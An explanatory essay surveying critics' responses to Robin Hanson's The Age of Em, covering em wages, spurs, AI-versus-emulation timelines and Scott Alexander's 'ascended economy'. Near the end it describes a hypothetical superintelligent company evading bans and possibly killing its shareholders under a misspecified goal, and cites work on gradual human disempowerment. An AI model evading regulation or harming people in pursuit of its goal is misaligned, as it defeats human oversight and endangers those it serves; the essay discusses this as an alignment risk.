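# Responses to The Age of Em: Scott Alexander, Bryan Caplan and other critics

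## What The Age of Em predicts

In *The Age of Em* (2016), George Mason University economist Robin Hanson describes a future economy in which copies of human minds, running on computers, do nearly all the work. These copies, which he calls ems (short for emulations), vastly outnumber ordinary people, work for most of their waking hours and earn little more than the cost of the hardware they run on. Hanson uses standard economics and the rest of social science to forecast what would happen if engineers could copy a human mind cheaply. He neither recommends this world nor warns against it. Economists, futurists, scientists and bloggers reviewed the book through 2016, often critically, and Hanson answered many of them on his blog, Overcoming Bias.

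### What an em is

An em is a working computer model of a particular person's brain. Making one through whole brain emulation would require a scan that records the brain in fine spatial and chemical detail, showing which cells are where and what they connect to. It would also require a model of how each type of brain cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals out, as well as a lot of cheap parallel computing. When the scan and cell models are combined and run, the result should respond to the world as the original brain would.

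In a talk also titled *The Age of Em*, Hanson compares emulating a brain to moving an old program onto a new computer. A programmer can write an emulator that makes the new machine look like the old one, and the program then runs without anyone understanding how it works. Similarly, the builders of an em would need to understand brain cells but not minds. Given eyes, ears, hands and a mouth, the em would talk and work like the person scanned. It would remember being that person, and somebody would have to convince it that it was now the copy. Hanson leaves it to others to decide whether an em is conscious or is the same person as the original. He thinks plenty of people have argued about those questions, but hardly anyone has asked what would happen.

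*Book Review*, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on Slate Star Codex, describes how an em would differ from a biological human. It has no natural body, so it doesn't need food or catch diseases, and it can live in a virtual world where luxuries cost next to nothing. It can borrow a robot body for physical jobs. It can also run faster or slower than a human brain, depending on how much hardware someone rents for it. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, from about a millionth of human speed up to about a million times human speed, and his best guess for a typical em is a thousand times human speed. Finally, an em is a computer file, so anyone with the file and spare hardware can make a second em with the same skills and memories. The two lead separate lives from then on.

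Hanson assumes that brains remain too poorly understood for anyone in the scenario to redesign an em. Only a limited set of mind tweaks is possible, which are small changes to the brain model comparable in effect to psychiatric drugs.

### Why copying drives wages down

Alexander gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose Google has a thousand programming jobs to fill. It can find one very good, very hard-working programmer and copy her a thousand times, instead of having to find a thousand good programmers.

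*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) had already argued that this growth in the supply of labour would make pay collapse, even for an excellent programmer. Its example is a contract lawyer who is indifferent to having more copies of herself, which it calls "uploads" rather than ems. She will agree to a copy if she thinks its life would be worth living, and that sets a minimum income below which she would refuse. If contract lawyers currently earn more than this minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan out of its wages, so nobody else has to pay for it. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage a little, and she has reason to stop making copies only when the wage has fallen to her minimum.

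Even if most uploads reject this reasoning, a handful who accept it can fill the whole market with copies of themselves. The wage then falls to near the lowest that any of them will accept. At that point there are more contract lawyers than before, but many of the original ones have lost their jobs, and a large fraction of those still working are copies of the same woman.

This process can push wages down only to what an em needs to pay for its hardware, energy and cooling, which is what "subsistence wage" means here. In the book, Hanson estimates that once ems scanned from 1,000 people are competing for jobs and 1,000 useful mind tweaks are available, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, well below what a biological human needs to live on. The result depends on enough ems being willing to copy themselves and on ems not organising to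 avoid competing with one another. Governments could also prevent it by restricting copying, but Hanson thinks this would take strong global coordination and intrusive surveillance of the world's computers.

Economists call such wages Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that wages sink to near subsistence whenever population can grow faster than output. Bryan Caplan, a George Mason colleague and sharp critic of Hanson's, wrote at Econlib (2016) that the Malthusian model has failed for centuries to describe biological humans but would work well once minds can be copied like software. Copying would also mostly eliminate the pay gap between kinds of worker. Lawyers earn more than janitors today partly because fewer people can do their job. If a brilliant lawyer is as easy to copy as anyone else, that premium disappears, and Hanson expects employers to hire more lawyers and fewer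 janitors.

"Subsistence" can mislead, though, because ems on these wages need not suffer hunger, sickness or grime. The investor Peter McCluskey, in Bayesian Investor's *The Age of Em* (2016), suggests that one could equally describe them as rich by present standards but with high living expenses.

### Spurs and copy clans

Copying also allows even very poor workers to be well rested. In Alexander's example, an em spends every day on holiday. Each morning its employer makes 1,000 copies of it, works them for twenty-four hours and deletes them, while the original continues its holiday. At any given moment, 1,000 of the 1,001 running ems, or 99.9%, are working. Each of the thousand remembers a life of constant holiday up to that morning and starts work rested and cheerful.

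The employer pays for 1,001 em-days of hardware and gets 1,000 days of work, so the holiday adds only 0.1 per cent to the cost of labour. By contrast, an em that works twelve hours in every twenty-four and rests for the other twelve at the same speed uses two hours of hardware for each hour of work.

In his talk, Hanson gives the example of a plumber who remembers working two hours a day for the last twenty years. Each day, when the plumber was ready for work, a thousand copies were actually made. Each copy did one two-hour job, and only one of them went on to the next day. Hanson reckons the plumber is at work more than 99% of the time.

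Hanson calls these short-lived copies spurs. Each does one task, often lasting about an hour of its own experience, and then ends or retires. He expects spurs to do most of the work in the em economy because they cut costs by a factor of two or three, but whatever a spur learns on the job is lost from the workforce when it ends or retires. When spurs have to deal with colleagues, the simplest arrangement is to copy the whole team together. Ronald Bailey explains in Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* that employers would copy the most successful teams as many times as they needed them.

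Hanson compares the ending of a spur to the end of a party for a guest who took a drug at the start, knowing that they would remember nothing of the evening afterwards. Towards the end of the night, the guest could think "I am about to die" or "I just won't remember this tomorrow". Hanson predicts that ems will take the second attitude towards their spurs, because ems who hold it will get along better in a competitive economy, and so there will be more of them. He does not claim that the attitude is philosophically correct. A spur can also retire instead of ending, since an em running at 1% of its working speed costs about 1% as much.

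All the ems descended from one scanned person form a copy clan. Hanson's book predicts that most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans, though in his talks he speaks of a few hundred. Employers would have no reason to copy anyone but the best, so a typical em would be about as exceptional, by present standards, as an Olympic gold medallist or a head of state. He also expects ems to be workaholic, married and religious more often than people are now, because those traits correlate with productivity today. Clan members would know and trust one another more than family members do, so clans would handle much of finance, law and politics.

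### Cities, biological humans and the length of the era

Most ems live in a few very dense, hot cities, where cooling pipes take up around half the volume. They crowd together because signals take time to travel. For example, two ems running at a thousand times human speed must be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticeable delay.

Biological humans all have to retire quickly. Some jobs survive ordinary automation because machines and people are good at different things. But Hanson told MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy that ems are so similar to people that, if they are better at any jobs, they are probably better at almost all of them. However, humans begin the era owning all the capital, and their investments would make them collectively very rich in an economy that doubles every month or so (a figure Caplan disputes). But anyone who owns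 little besides the ability to work, and has no insurance or share in someone else's wealth, would starve. Hanson hopes ems would leave human property alone, much as workers today do not rob pensioners, but he does not guarantee it.

The era lasts a year or two by the calendar. Ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience that as one or two thousand years, so they would see their civilisation as stable and long-lived. Hanson does not try to predict what follows.

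### Method and stated confidence

Hanson assumes that ems exist and are cheap, then goes through one academic field after another, applying its standard results. He assumes competitive markets with little regulation, and he describes the em world once it has settled down, leaving aside most of the transition. He picks the outcome that looks most likely, or, if several look about equally likely, tends to pick the one that is easiest to analyse. He describes what he expects to happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, not what he would like to happen.

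The book contains hundreds of forecasts made this way, including how ems would swear. Hanson told Andy Fitch, in *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, that he almost never combines several details to reach a further conclusion. This makes the forecasts less fragile than a long chain of guesses, and a reader can reject many of them and keep most of the rest.

The futurist and computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, quotes Hanson on how confident he is in his predictions. Hanson puts the chance that events unfold exactly as described at "much less than one in a thousand", but he expects his analysis to be a useful guide to many futures that merely resemble the scenario. He expects it to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% whether or not they do. If the analysis is no use when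 the assumptions fail, these figures suggest a chance of about one in three that the assumptions hold. This is only a rough estimate, because both figures are lower bounds.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, Hanson asks critics to accept the scenario's premises and judge how well each forecast matches what simple, widely accepted theory implies. He then wants them to compare his record with what other social science professors would have managed at the same task. He asks them not to judge him much on how likely the scenario is or on whether they like it.

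### How reviewers received the book

Few reviewers kept to those terms. Hanson's *Age of Em Criticism* surveys the early reviews. Newspapers were mostly intrigued. Sarah O'Connor in the *Financial Times* called the book "fascinating", but noted that not everyone would accept that ems are possible or that present-day social theory would still apply to them. The economist Tyler Cowen liked the book more as an indirect commentary on today's world than for its official subject.

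Critics objected to different parts of the book. Sandberg, who has worked on brain emulation, thought Hanson had done too little to show that it was plausible. The physicist Richard Jones denied that it would be possible any time soon and criticised almost everything else in the book except the physics. Two reviewers doubted that wages would fall as low as Hanson predicts. Neerav Kingsland, an education reformer, wondered whether copying oneself might become taboo, and the economist Peter St Onge doubted that the value of human-like labour would fall so far, however many workers there were. Caplan granted the technology for the sake of argument but complained at Econlib that the reasoning built on it was not rigorous. Hanson remarked on Overcoming Bias that many of the book's critics were really critics of social science, who accepted guesses about the future based on physics or computer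 science but not on economics.

In *Caplan on Age of Em*, Hanson wrote that most people find the book too weird and a minority find it not weird enough. The minority expect rapid progress in AI that engineers design or train without copying a brain, so ems look slow and quaint to them. This minority wrote reviews, while those who thought the book too weird mostly kept quiet. Hanson thanked Caplan for saying in public what others had only thought.

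Alexander is in the minority. He enjoyed the book enormously, recommended it, and ended by wondering whether it was weird enough. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander accepts nearly everything in the book about its main subject, what would happen if cheap ems were the next great change. Hanson says they differ only on how likely ems are to come next and how much the civilisation they build would be worth, two side questions on which he claims less expertise.

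## Would emulated minds arrive before AI built from scratch?

Hanson's em economy can only come about if cheap ems arrive before AI built from scratch. If that AI came first and could do most jobs, employers would have little reason to pay for an emulated human. In 2016, Hanson estimated that ems would arrive well before such AI. Alexander thought AI would come first, and events since then have supported him, although some of his arguments were weaker than others.

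### Hanson's estimate

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview with John Horgan, Hanson said the technologies behind ems were not good enough yet but probably would be within roughly a century. Horgan asked how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree, and that engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain.

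Hanson got his figure for AI built from scratch by asking people who worked on it. He was an AI researcher himself from 1985 to 1993. In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, he describes returning to a conference in his old field and guessing that it had come 5–10% of the way to human-level ability in twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans roughly agreed. The demonstration that most impressed him was a program that wrote sentences describing simple videos. Human judges rated about 27% of the sentences as true and only 8% as describing something important in the video.

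If a field covers 10% of the distance to human level in 20 years, the whole distance takes 20 ÷ 0.10 = 200 years. At 5%, it takes 400. Twenty years had already passed, so 180 to 380 remained. In the book, Hanson estimates that half of AI's subfields will reach human level in about two to four centuries. He adds that a broadly capable AI would probably take longer because it needs human-level ability in most subfields. Alexander reports this estimate as "at least 400 years", which treats the upper end of Hanson's range as the minimum.

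Hanson measures the remaining work in doublings of the economy, which would come much faster once ems exist. At one doubling every fifteen years, three centuries is twenty doublings. Suppose ems arrive halfway, with ten doublings to go. If the em economy doubles every month, AI built from scratch follows ten months later, but ems running at a thousand times human speed would experience those months as about eight centuries. In his review, McCluskey says that one of the assumptions he finds most uncertain is that intelligence is hard enough to understand for ems to live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds it from scratch. A large part of the forecast depends on this assumption, because Hanson also needs it to explain why nobody redesigns the ems themselves.

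The survey behind the estimate was small, though Hanson kept adding to it until 2017, and its answers varied a lot. Wendy Hall said that computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way to human ability in twenty years, while Claire Cardie said 20% for natural language processing. Boi Faltings said that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human ability two decades earlier. Some researchers saw progress slowing, but in 2016 Henry Kautz said language research had sped up over the previous five years.

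AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, put a similar question to many more researchers in 2016. Its *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolates from both sets of answers and gets 372 years to human-level AI from Hanson's and 36 from its own. Even the answers from researchers with at least twenty years in their subfield implied only 142 years. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, AI Impacts suggests that Hanson may have happened to ask people in slow subfields, or that people chatting with him tend to agree with him.

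Projecting a constant pace over centuries is also odd. The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold in the two decades before 2012, and that growth helped them cover their 5–10%. At the slow end of Hanson's range, the same increase would have to happen nineteen more times, multiplying computing power by 10⁵⁷. Physics doesn't allow that much computing power, and human brains run on vastly less. A researcher's sense of the percentage covered is therefore a poor guide to the time remaining.

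In *AGI Timelines* (2016), McCluskey found another weakness in Hanson's argument. Hanson relied on the rate of progress in the median subfield, which makes sense if AI needs success in most subfields. But some subfields are guesses about which method will work, and one good method can make the others obsolete. McCluskey's example was neural networks overtaking genetic algorithms. This is more or less what happened next, as large neural networks took over translation, image recognition and question answering within a few years, regardless of how slowly those fields had moved before.

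### Alexander's objections

Alexander complains that Hanson held the two technologies to different standards. In published surveys, AI researchers generally expected human-level AI within fifty years. Hanson set those surveys aside in favour of his own conversations, but as far as Alexander could tell, he hadn't asked a single neuroscientist when brain scanning and simulation would be ready. His estimate of a century for ems rested on a few hopeful articles by futurists.

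Hanson had a reason to distrust the surveys. People tend to badly underestimate how long their own projects will take, and asking about past progress is one way to correct for that. McCluskey thinks both approaches are worth having, and cites the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock's advice to balance them. But Hanson corrected only his AI estimate. It's hard to see how applying the same method to twenty years of progress in brain emulation would have implied a shorter wait than for AI.

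Alexander's argument about funding is weaker. He expected AI research to speed up as the economy grew and investment increased. Hanson had argued that extra funding usually produces a much less than proportionate increase in progress, citing a paper by Alston and colleagues (2011) on government-funded agricultural research and crop productivity. Alexander objects that crop research is a poor guide to AI, and that private research spending usually has larger effects than public spending. But McCluskey points out that Hanson discusses funding in three places in the book, and Alexander quotes the only one that omits a second source, Ulku (2004), which covers total research spending in thirty countries. Alexander also overstates Hanson's claim by paraphrasing it as research having no effect on progress. Even if returns are less than proportionate, a huge increase in spending can still produce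 a lot of progress.

He then argued from the history of engineering that engineers have usually found another way to do a job before anyone understood how living things do it. Cars use combustion engines instead of artificial muscle, and the Wright brothers' first plane didn't flap its wings. Hanson could answer that emulation requires only copying the brain, not explaining it, but the copy still needs an accurate model of every type of cell, and Alexander doubted that anyone knew what to put in one. Scientists weren't sure of the importance of small molecules or of glial cells, the brain cells that aren't neurons.

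Attempts at emulation had also gone badly. Alexander describes repeated failures to simulate a nematode worm, one of the simplest animals with a nervous system. The leading project, OpenWorm, was "reluctant to make bold claims" about how closely its model matched a real worm's behaviour. A $1.3 billion attempt to simulate a small part of a rat's brain had become a famous failure, partly because of politics. Meanwhile, AI programs were beating chess grandmasters. This is Alexander's best argument, because it compares what each field had achieved.

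Sandberg was more optimistic about emulation. In his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he wrote that there are fairly strong arguments that it is plausible. That is a reply to critics who think emulation is impossible, but it doesn't show that ems would arrive before AI built from scratch.

Alexander was most annoyed by Hanson's treatment of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves its own design and rapidly becomes far more capable. Hanson writes that it looks "suspiciously like a super-villain comic book plot", with a lone genius and a secret laboratory. Alexander replies that the inventor could just as well be Google or a university. He thinks a sudden leap in AI is no stranger than most of civilisation passing from humans to ems in a year or two.

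Alexander thinks Hanson's own scenario is closer to science fiction. The spaceships in Star Wars can cross the galaxy but still have human pilots, because audiences want stories about people. Hanson similarly keeps human-like workers at the centre of his economy, whereas Alexander expects that any ems would soon be drugged and altered until they were effectively inhuman. The comparison may explain the em story's appeal, but it isn't evidence about when ems or AI would arrive. Doubting an intelligence explosion doesn't help Hanson much either, since AI could overtake ems through steady improvement.

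McCluskey mostly agrees with Hanson's arguments against an intelligence explosion but thinks they are weaker than they appear. He also expects clever, fast ems to speed up AI research. Even granting Hanson's assumptions about ems, he gives only about a 15% chance that Hanson is basically right about the timing of other AI.

### Hanson's later answers

Hanson didn't address these objections in his reply to Alexander, but he has defended his view of AI elsewhere. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI researchers' fifty-year forecasts deserve little trust because researchers answer differently when the question is reworded, for example to ask when most people will lose their jobs. He also saw no sign that the AI boom at the time was different from earlier ones.

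Hanson addresses the order of arrival in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written when GPT-3 and DALL-E were in the news. His median date for human-level AI is roughly 2150, and he would happily bet against it arriving within thirty years. AI demonstrations in 1983 impressed him so much that he left graduate school to work on AI, but he says similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He would rather look at what people pay for. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines more than computers, and computers more than AI, whose share had been rising very slowly.

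Asked this way, Hanson guesses that emulations are only "a bit more likely" than systems based on language models to reach human level first, a much narrower lead than one century against two to four. His payment test is a sensible check on whether AI has displaced workers so far, but it can miss a rapid change in AI's abilities because employers take time to adopt new tools.

He also thinks the book is worth having even if its scenario is unlikely. He told Horgan that any scenario with at least a 1% chance of happening deserves a book.

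### AI and brain emulation in late 2026

AI built from scratch now does a lot of skilled work. The economist Jason Furman, who used to run the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026) that about ten people using AI could now do most of what its staff of about thirty-five did. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, quoted in Tabarrok's *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), doesn't expect ever again to be needed to prove a theorem. AI systems can often complete massive programming tasks if the results are easy to check, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026).

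In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2034, which would be easier than matching people at every kind of thinking. He thinks AI is already clever enough in some sense, but still gets confused and lacks situational awareness.

Brain emulation has advanced too, though much of the progress is in mapping which neurons connect to which. To emulate a brain, researchers need more than this map, called a connectome. They also need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs and how the connections change as the animal learns.

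The nematode worm shows how large that gap is. It has 302 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring map for decades. Yet *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2026), an article by neuroscientists in The Transmitter, proposes it for a first real attempt at working out a whole brain from its molecules up. The most advanced simulation, BAAIWorm, reproduces basic movements. But *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), an analysis on an online forum, notes that the simulation can't learn, because its connections have fixed strengths, and that it doesn't model any particular worm. An em would have to learn on the job and reproduce a particular person, including their memories.

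Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping the complete male fruit fly brain* announces a complete wiring diagram of the male fruit fly's brain and central nervous system. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* summarises a survey of the field by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. The summary reports that models of the whole fly brain can reproduce the activity of some known circuits. It adds that current maps trace the outlines of cells but leave out key proteins, which makes them less useful for building models.

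In early 2026 the company Eon Systems claimed to have uploaded a fly. Its video showed an animated brain beside a virtual fly that walked, groomed and looked for banana. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026) disputes the claim and notes that many fly neuroscientists had thought such a feat was probably decades away. One of Eon's founders has since described the fly as a "partial upload" that uses simplified neurons, which add up their inputs and fire when the total passes a threshold. Eon lists Hanson and Sandberg as advisers.

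Nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse brain yet, let alone a human one. Max Schons, who co-wrote the 2025 report, guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation might cost about a billion dollars and arrive in the 2030s, if emulation works on much smaller brains first. A human emulation might follow by the late 2040s for tens of billions, though he allows for another 20 to 50 years. On these figures, Hanson's "roughly a century" for ems still looks reasonable, or even cautious, but his forecast for AI was wrong.

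More capable AI could speed up emulation research, but some steps would stay slow. The forum analysis estimates that human emulation would still take about a year or more after human-level AI, because lab-grown neurons need months to mature, and testing on mice and scanning a human brain would take months more. It also estimates that one emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 high-end AI chips and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, which is tens to hundreds of times what a human costs for the same amount of thinking. These estimates are rough, and chips will get cheaper. But cheaper chips also make other AI cheaper, so ems could eventually exist without ever being the cheapest workers.

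### Which conclusions survive if AI comes first

Hanson's central argument about growth applies to any worker that can be copied, whether an em or another kind of AI. He points out that a typical factory today produces as much value in a few months as it costs to build. The economy can't double that quickly because factories don't make workers, and people take decades to raise. Once factories can also make workers, he thinks the economy could double every few months. Sandberg agrees that either kind of copyable worker would transform growth. Caplan, who disputes the growth forecast, also complains at Econlib that Hanson exaggerates the difference between ems and other general AI.

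The predicted fall in wages towards the cost of hardware also applies to AI built from scratch. Wages may fall further, because Hanson's contract lawyer would refuse to be copied for less than her minimum income, while a program can be copied without its consent. The fall still depends on competition, since a company that controlled the only good model could charge more. As in Hanson's scenario, people would need savings or a share in someone else's wealth, and employers could start a copy for one task and end it afterwards.

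But human workers might not all lose their jobs at the same time. Hanson expects ems to take almost every job at once because they are so similar to people, whereas the abilities of AI built from scratch are much more uneven. Aaronson may never need to prove another theorem, but he still has to unload his own dishwasher. Furman's estimate also still leaves work for ten people.

AI built from scratch wouldn't necessarily fit the forecasts that depend on human psychology, such as those about trust between members of a copy clan, marriage, religion, swearing, and spurs' calm attitude towards their own ending. Some of Hanson's reassurance about biological humans also doesn't apply. He expects retired ems to have savings to protect, much as humans would, and so to support laws that protect everyone's property. An AI that never retires or saves would have no such interest unless its designers gave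 it one.

Hanson chose ems partly because they are easier to predict. Sandberg recalls him arguing that it is hard to say anything about a world run by designed AI, while neuroscience and economics at least limit what an em could be like. Most of the book's claims about daily life depend on those limits.

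## Would em lives be good? Scott Alexander's ascended economy and Hanson's defence

If ems came first, most of the world's minds would soon be poor and work nearly all the time. Hanson doesn't think that would make their lives bad. Alexander is less sure, and he fears that competition would keep changing ems until they had little left that we value.

### Hanson's defence of subsistence lives

Hanson points out that almost all animals have lived at subsistence level, as did almost all humans until a few hundred years ago, and that about a billion people still do. He argues that ems would escape most of the misery of poverty. In a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson writes that poor ems need not suffer hunger, exhaustion, pain or hard labour. The review in Reason quotes his prediction that in virtual reality they will never see or taste "anything ugly or disgusting". He expects their meeting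 places to look much like today's offices, bars and parks. He also expects low crime and unemployment, and a vast choice of entertainment for anyone with free time.

Many ems would have little free time, but Hanson expects employers to copy people who love working and so wouldn't mind. "To most ems, it seems good to be an em," according to the book's website.

Caplan is unimpressed by the appeal to history. He imagines a middle-class American whose child will earn a subsistence wage. He thinks telling this parent that nearly every animal that ever lived had the same fate would only make things worse. He is right that poverty isn't good just because it is common. Hanson does better when he describes the hardships em poverty wouldn't involve, though Caplan thinks Hanson also greatly overstates the quality of em lives.

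Hanson knows that many readers will dislike the em world. He says em lives may differ from ours as much as ours differ from farmers' lives, or farmers' lives from foragers'. He accepts that readers who reject the em world may be staying true to their core values. But he asks them to look at it first as a typical resident would, and to consider what ems enjoy, what they take pride in and what they would criticise about us.

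### Alexander's answer

Alexander credits Hanson with predicting values that will really upset people. In his review on Slate Star Codex, he complains that many people say they welcome whatever values the future brings but imagine only values slightly more progressive than their own. He recalls a science-fiction story set in a fairly ordinary future, except that rape was legal and people regarded objections to it as bigotry. Readers were furious with the author for even imagining it.

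Alexander is less sure that Hanson deserves credit for not being upset himself. The em era has little crime, enough food and full employment, but so does the society in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, which breeds and drugs its citizens to be content. He says the whole point of such fiction is that people value other things besides material security.

Alexander concedes that our ancestors would have found our era as horrifying as some of us find the em era, and that it's hard to object on utilitarian grounds if everyone is really happy working eighteen hours a day. But he doesn't think this obliges him to give up his own values. He admits that they are "provincial and arbitrary", but he would still make any sacrifice to defend them.

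This doesn't refute Hanson, who had already allowed that readers might reject the em future for this reason. The comparison with Huxley is also imperfect. Hanson's typical em likes work because the person it was copied from did, and nobody had to condition either of them. A world full of contented workaholics has less variety than ours, but such people already exist. The comparison is much closer if employers can edit their workers' minds, as Alexander expects.

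### The battery company

Alexander's worse scenario, the ascended economy, draws partly on the philosopher Nick Land, though Alexander warns that he may be misreading Land. He illustrates it with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor wants technology to improve people's lives, the workers want to support their families, and the chief executive wants a very big yacht. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but everyone involved wants the money or the batteries for some other purpose.

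Then the company replaces its workers with robots, the inventor with an algorithm that searches for better battery designs, and the chief executive with a superintelligent program. Each decision raises profits. Next, the human shareholders disappear, leaving only banks that lend to the company to increase their own value. The soccer mom disappears too, and the company now sells its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials between other companies.

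Finally, the same thing happens throughout the economy. Automated banks lend to automated firms, which supply other automated firms. They build mines, roads and factories, and perhaps spaceships to reach more raw materials. By today's measures this economy would be thriving, but Alexander calls it "utterly pointless". The review describes it as the natural end of the economic system, because firms can gain efficiency at each step by removing people.

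### What the follow-up essay changed

Many readers questioned this, and Alexander tried again in *Ascended Economy?* on Slate Star Codex. He presents the battery story as only slightly edited, but he has given the company some shareholders who are saving for retirement and dropped the claim that no humans are left because keeping them is inefficient.

In the essay, Alexander first considers how an economy could run without human customers. In his example, one company turns steel into mining robots and sells them for money or cheap steel. Another uses mining robots to produce steel, which it sells for money or cheap robots. The two could keep trading and expanding forever, even if no person wanted steel or robots. He notes that one such loop would be enough, though he doesn't know whether a whole economy could get into one.

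Alexander then explains why it probably wouldn't happen on purpose. The first companies had to sell to people, and later ones could sell to those companies, so every chain of sales should lead back to some human demand. A very rich person could pay to set up a closed loop, but has no obvious reason to. Similarly, if funds own companies and other funds own those funds, people should still be the shareholders of last resort, though he asks in brackets whether he has this right.

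The remaining possibility is an accident, as when two bidding algorithms pushed the price of a book about fly genetics above $20 million without anyone intending it. Alexander also worries about gradual drift. If a hundred layers of firms separate a mining company from any human customer, and each layer's goals differ slightly from those of the layer below it, the last layer's goals could be far from the original purpose. As an invented example, if each layer kept 99% of that purpose, only about 37% would remain after a hundred layers. His real example is a proposal to spend millions on floating platforms halfway between New York and London, so that traders could exploit the time light takes to cross the Atlantic. He isn't sure which human need that serves. Still, every customer in the chain can stop buying, so serious drift requires buyers who don't notice or don't care.

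People might also deliberately create firms with non-human goals. Alexander imagines a philanthropist who sets up an automated charity to support mathematical research. He argues that if the charity holds 0.1% of the money, it directs only 0.1% of the economy. But that share could grow, because a fund that reinvests all its returns will outgrow human owners who earn the same returns and spend some of them.

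Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give another reason not to rely too much on human customers and shareholders in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which cites both Alexander's essay and Hanson's book. They argue that even small, steady improvements in AI can weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. People have explicit means of control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and they also have influence because these systems need human participation to work. Both kinds of influence weaken as AI replaces human labour and thought. People might therefore still own every company on paper while having less and less say in what the companies do.

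### Regulation and AI alignment

Alexander's revised scenario could go very well for people at first. Governments and charities might give every citizen a few shares, and the economy could become so productive that it shipped glacier water from Pluto to the very rich.

Alexander's long-term worry is that automated companies would be hard to control. Companies already look for loopholes in the rules and sometimes capture the regulators. An automated company would have no moral limits except those its programmers built in, and it might run on computers in many countries. Alexander's example is a ride-sharing app that takes payment in Bitcoin and pays a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to shut the app down.

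Once such companies become as intelligent as people, regulating them becomes the same problem as aligning AI, which means getting an AI system to pursue what people want. If Brazil banned paving over the Amazon, a superintelligent company with the goal of making money would treat the ban as an obstacle, and Alexander expects it would find a way round it. The company might even kill its own shareholders if its designers had told it to maximise shareholder value without also telling it to keep the shareholders alive.

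Alexander doesn't expect this future, because he thinks superintelligence would probably emerge in a laboratory and transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it. He thinks the ascended economy would follow from Hanson's assumptions of slow AI progress, fast growth and no sudden intelligence explosion, once human-like ems stop being important workers. He adds that it probably wouldn't be so bad for the first couple of years. Hanson's em era lasts only a year or two, so much of what Alexander fears could happen after the book's forecasts end.

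In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg writes that an ascended economy could be far more terrifying than a world of poor ems, because what gives humanity its value could disappear. He links this danger to Nick Bostrom's earlier essay "The future of human evolution", and says researchers don't yet have good tools for analysing such scenarios.

### How ems could become machines

Alexander places the em economy partway between today's world and the ascended economy. Ems have lost their biological bodies and the ability to have children in the normal way. Ems with no leisure are closer to the ascended economy, and tweaks to their minds could take them most of the rest of the way.

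Tweaks could do more than present-day drugs because an em has no body to suffer side effects, and a technician could apply a tweak to one small brain region. Research would also go faster, because a laboratory could make thousands of copies of a test subject, give different tweaks to different groups, and use a saved copy to restore any that died. A commenter on Hanson's reply describes a commercial incentive too. If one modified em did the same work with 10% less computing, its copies could take over a whole industry, and the researchers could charge 5% of the copies' wages.

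Hanson predicts that ems may suppress their sex drive, since sex takes time and they don't need it to reproduce. He suggests the effect might be temporary, perhaps with a switch the em controls. Alexander, a psychiatrist, replies that he can already suppress sex drive with enough Paxil, an antidepressant. He expects it to happen "about ten minutes" after the em era begins.

Alexander then considers stimulants such as Adderall, which help people concentrate but can cause addiction and damage health. Employers would worry much less about these problems if they could reload a damaged mind from a backup. They could keep every worker permanently on an improved stimulant, so that no one's attention could wander. Alexander refers to a song by Zack Davis about an em who drafts contracts and starts thinking about philosophy at work, and suggests that the employer could raise the em's dose instead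 of terminating him.

Alexander's last example is wireheading, the direct stimulation of the brain's reward centres. An em that controlled its own reward centres could feel wonderful all day, and leisure would hardly matter. But an employer might control them instead. Hanson expects little slavery among ems, partly because free workers on subsistence wages would cost no more than slaves. Alexander thinks having someone else control your reward centres would be worse than slavery. If workers were also given permanent stimulants, they might never think about anything except the current task, or want to. He sees almost no interesting difference between that world and the ascended economy. The ems might be conscious, but he isn't sure what that would mean if they did nothing interesting with their consciousness.

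### Hanson's reply

Hanson thinks Alexander underestimates how useful ordinary human behaviour is. Breaks make workers more productive, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who do only the immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships and pay attention to office politics. Love and sex can help people form and keep those relationships. Evolution gave people these habits because they helped our ancestors compete, so Hanson expects employers to repair and reuse them. He told Horgan that ems would inherit mostly the same range of desires as humans, even those that no longer serve a purpose.

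Hanson also accuses Alexander of valuing leisure so highly that he can't see people absorbed in their work as having moral value. Alexander has a demanding full-time job and also writes long essays, and Hanson says an em economy would want many copies of him pretty much as he is. He adds that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so we should be able to see value in hard-working ems.

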